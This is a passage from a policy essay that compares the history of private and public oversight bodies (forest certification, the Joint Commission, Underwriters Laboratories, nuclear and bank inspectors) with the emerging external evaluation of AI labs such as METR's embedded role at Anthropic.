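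Certification had no legal force, so the timber industry could set up a competing label, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, in 1994. ForestEthics and Greenpeace complained to the federal government that this label misled buyers, according to *SFI “Greenwashing” Complaint Filed with Federal Trade Commission* (2013). The FSC also had problems. Bartley (2017) used fieldwork in Indonesia to examine the limits of certification there in *Transnational Private Regulation in Practice*. Greenpeace International supported the FSC from the start but left in 2018 because it thought the scheme was failing to protect forests in some high-risk regions.

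### Hospitals

American surgeons were setting standards for hospitals decades before most states licensed hospitals. In 1918 the American College of Surgeons adopted five basic requirements, such as an organised staff of qualified doctors. The college estimated that the share of hospitals meeting them rose from 20% to 90% by 1935, according to the National Health Policy Forum's *Hospital Oversight in Medicare*. In 1951 the college joined with other medical bodies and the hospitals' own association to found what is now the Joint Commission, which hospitals pay to inspect them.

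In 1965 Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and needed to approve thousands of hospitals quickly. The Joint Commission already accredited about 60% of them. Congress let accredited hospitals into Medicare without a government inspection, and officials adopted the commission's standards. The Harvard Kennedy School's *Joint Commission Memo* argues that the law helped give the commission a monopoly.

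Critics complained almost immediately that some standards were too low, and some went to court over whether the government could delegate the job. In 1972 Congress let officials re-inspect a sample of accredited hospitals and remove approval from those that failed. In these checks, state inspectors found problems at 157 of 500 accredited hospitals between 2000 and 2002, and the Joint Commission had missed problems at 123 of the 157, according to American Medical News (2004).

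GAO's *Medicare* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, found that officials lacked the power over the Joint Commission that they had over every other accreditor. Congress ended the commission's special status in 2008, when the commission accredited 88% of the country's hospitals, according to AORN's *Joint Commission Must Reapply for Hospital Deeming Authority*. The commission then had to apply for approval like its competitors. It still dominates the field, and its current approval runs until 2030.

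The Joint Commission's commercial ties lasted longer. In the 1980s it set up a consulting subsidiary, so a hospital could buy advice from an affiliate of its inspector. In June 2026 Medicare's administrators adopted a rule that limits such consulting and bars some other conflicts of interest, as Dinsmore's *Watching the Watchmen* explains. The AI Evaluator Forum wants a similar limit for embedded evaluators.

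It is unclear whether private accreditation works better than public inspection. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018), published in the *BMJ*, used the records of 4.2 million patients to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed. Death rates did not differ significantly. According to a news report by Crist, 22.4% of patients with common medical conditions returned to hospital soon after leaving an accredited hospital, compared with 23.2% of those who left a state-reviewed hospital.

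*Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (Pellegrini, 2019) objected that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve, and cited a count in which only 2% of studies had negative results. The column appeared in the bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, which co-founded the Joint Commission. The objection has some merit, because accreditation could improve fire safety without affecting deaths from pneumonia. The *BMJ* study compared two kinds of inspection, so it does not show that hospitals would be just as safe without inspections.

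Which private inspector a hospital uses doesn't seem to make much difference either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, a newer competitor. The two groups differed significantly on only one of 24 measures, about as many as chance alone would produce.

### Product testing

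Fire insurers paid for the first American laboratory that specialised in electrical safety, because they had to pay for fire damage. In 1893 an electrician, William Merrill, came to Chicago to inspect wiring at the World's Fair. The next year he opened a small laboratory with insurers' support, and in 1901 it became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). By about 1917 manufacturers' fees covered its costs.

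Manufacturers paid those fees because insurers, city inspectors and shops increasingly expected UL's mark. In the 1970s the federal workplace safety agency named UL and one other laboratory in its rules on electrical equipment. A competitor challenged this arrangement, and in 1988 the agency opened the work to any laboratory that met its criteria. UL moved its testing business into a for-profit company in 2012 and sold shares in it to the public in 2024, though a nonprofit kept majority control.

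Since 1936, Consumers Union has bought products in shops, tested them and published the results, without taking advertising. It hasn't needed manufacturers' permission because their products are already on sale. Similarly, METR can test DeepSeek's models without the company's permission because they can be downloaded.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What prompted action | Who paid | Legal power gained | What became of the critics | How long it took |
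|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists | Hiroshima and an army-backed bill | Members and sympathisers | None for their federation; civilian officials took control | Some became official advisers | 15 months |
| NRDC's seismic stations | Deadlock over a test ban | NRDC's donors | None | NRDC kept opposing American policy | 4 years until the Senate approved two older treaties |
| INPO | Three Mile Island | Nuclear companies | None; the NRC relies on its training reviews | Reluctant members accepted tougher reviews | Under a year to set up, about 5 to gain authority |
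| Resident nuclear inspectors | Weak inspections, then Three Mile Island | Government, later mostly through industry fees | Unrestricted access, for officials only | Anti-nuclear groups stayed outside | A few years to reach every plant |
| EDF and McDonald's | Protests about packaging | EDF's donors | None | EDF became a partner; Greenpeace kept campaigning | 23 years from EDF's founding |
| Forest certification | Deforestation and a failed treaty | Foundations, then certified businesses too | None | Greenpeace joined, then left | 1 year from first grant to founding |
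| Joint Commission | Poor hospitals, then Medicare's launch | Hospitals | Its approval gave entry to Medicare | They won spot checks, then an end to its special status | 47 years to gain legal status, 43 more to lose its privileges |
| UL | Electrical fires | Insurers, then manufacturers | A federal agency accepted its mark | Rival laboratories won the right to compete | 118 years to become a for-profit company |

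### Four outcomes and their conditions

Governments took over the work where they saw a threat to national security or public safety and already had legal control. In 1946 the American government owned the nuclear laboratories and the material for bombs. The NRC could place inspectors in power plants because no plant may operate without its licence. After a year of incidents involving AI agents, American officials treat AI as a security problem, but the government lacks similar legal control over labs, which need no federal licence to train or release a model. The SAFE AI Act would supply that control, but it is only a draft.

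Governments have **delegated to private bodies** when officials were in a hurry and a private organisation already covered much of the field. Both conditions held when Medicare launched. American officials are somewhat rushed over AI too, as the White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors shows, but no AI evaluator has nearly the reach the Joint Commission had in 1965.

AI evaluators' methods are also less mature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found in January that even the best outside assessments lacked features that are standard in other industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from short audits of a single system to continuous checks that could withstand deception by the company. METR's access at Anthropic has since narrowed the gap at one lab.

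Congress could still delegate, as the bills that rely on independent verification organisations propose, but early standards may be hard to change once they have legal force. Medicare's first hospital rules, which officials had taken from the Joint Commission, stood for 20 years without significant revision.

Testing became a business where there were many products to test, laboratories could repeat the tests cheaply, and someone other than the manufacturer insisted on them. UL had thousands of potential customers and insurers who bore the losses. There are only about five frontier AI labs, and insurers do not yet play the role they played for UL. According to an argument published in Fortune (2026), insurers cannot easily cover catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted outside assessments to rely on. Evaluators, in turn, are waiting for insurers to create demand for those assessments.

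The conditions are closer to being met for companies that use AI agents. There are many of them, and they face more ordinary losses, such as leaked data or damaged systems, which an insurer could price from past claims. Apollo Research already plans to sell such companies monitoring tools. If testing becomes a business there, evaluators will have some of the same reasons to please clients as the rating agencies that charged bond issuers.

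Environmentalists divided into partners and campaigners when companies had reputations to protect, small improvements were possible without a new law, and each side had its own source of money. AI safety organisations are already divided this way, with METR working inside Anthropic and PauseAI demonstrating outside. Labs care about their reputations, and evaluators can suggest limited fixes, such as better monitoring. The groups' funding is less separate than EDF's and Greenpeace's was, because Dustin Moskovitz's money supports both MIRI and groups that work with labs.

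Organisations that partner with AI labs may also achieve less than EDF did. McDonald's saved money by changing its packaging, whereas a lab that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor. A partnership is likely to work best on measures that cost the lab little, so campaigners and legislators will probably have to press for the expensive ones.

The four outcomes can occur together. Nuclear power has government inspectors, a private body that reviews its own members, and protesters who want the plants closed. AI could likewise have government testers for the most dangerous capabilities and commercial testers for everyday products.

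### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners who work inside large banks. Both work in the company's offices, read internal documents and question staff, but their legal positions are very different.

Federal law lets an examiner look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If regulators find unsafe practices, they can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. METR can publish criticism, but it cannot compel Anthropic to answer a question or change a decision. Federal law also makes some senior examiners wait a year before taking a job with a bank they examined.

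Size is another difference. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that the comparison "works against" Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Krell thought six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the lab's documents. METR can reduce this problem by choosing a few important questions, as it did with AI's contribution to research, but that doesn't mean it has checked everything else.

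METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it can tell the public what it finds. Examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, and banks may not normally disclose them. This secrecy is meant to prevent panics, but it also makes weak supervision hard for outsiders to notice. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had identified many of the bank's problems but had not done enough to make it fix them.

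Banks can also sometimes choose their regulator. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its legal status in 2007, which brought it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency that had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. AI developers could make a similar choice under any scheme that let them pick their own verifier.

Resident nuclear inspectors are a better model for AI than bank examiners. They have a legal right to enter plants and the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down and publishes most of its inspection reports. An AI law based on this model would keep METR's freedom to publish and add the powers that METR lacks.

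### Survivors and speed

These histories overrepresent organisations that lasted. UL and the Joint Commission have published their own timelines, and EDF has issued press releases marking anniversaries of its partnership with McDonald's. Closed laboratories, unwanted forest labels and partnerships that companies quietly dropped have left fewer records. The surviving organisations also supply many of the figures on their own success. The cases therefore show what can happen and suggest why, but they cannot show how often a new evaluator becomes as established as UL or how often a partnership produces nothing.

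AI is also changing much faster than any of these fields did. UL could use a written standard for fuses for years, and the NRC's inspectors may watch the same reactor for decades. The Joint Commission inspects a hospital every three years, but in that time an AI lab would replace its best model several times. An AI evaluator has to keep changing its tests, so it has less chance to build the long record that made UL's mark valuable.

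The institutions around AI have moved quickly too. METR went from short, informal tests to a place inside a lab in under four years, while EDF formed its partnership with McDonald's 23 years after its founding. But correcting a badly designed system may still take as long as it did in older fields, because it depends on legislatures, courts and agencies. For example, Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* reports that Medicare's administrators first proposed their new rules for accreditors in early 2024. The AHA, the hospitals' trade association, says the rules take effect in June 2027.
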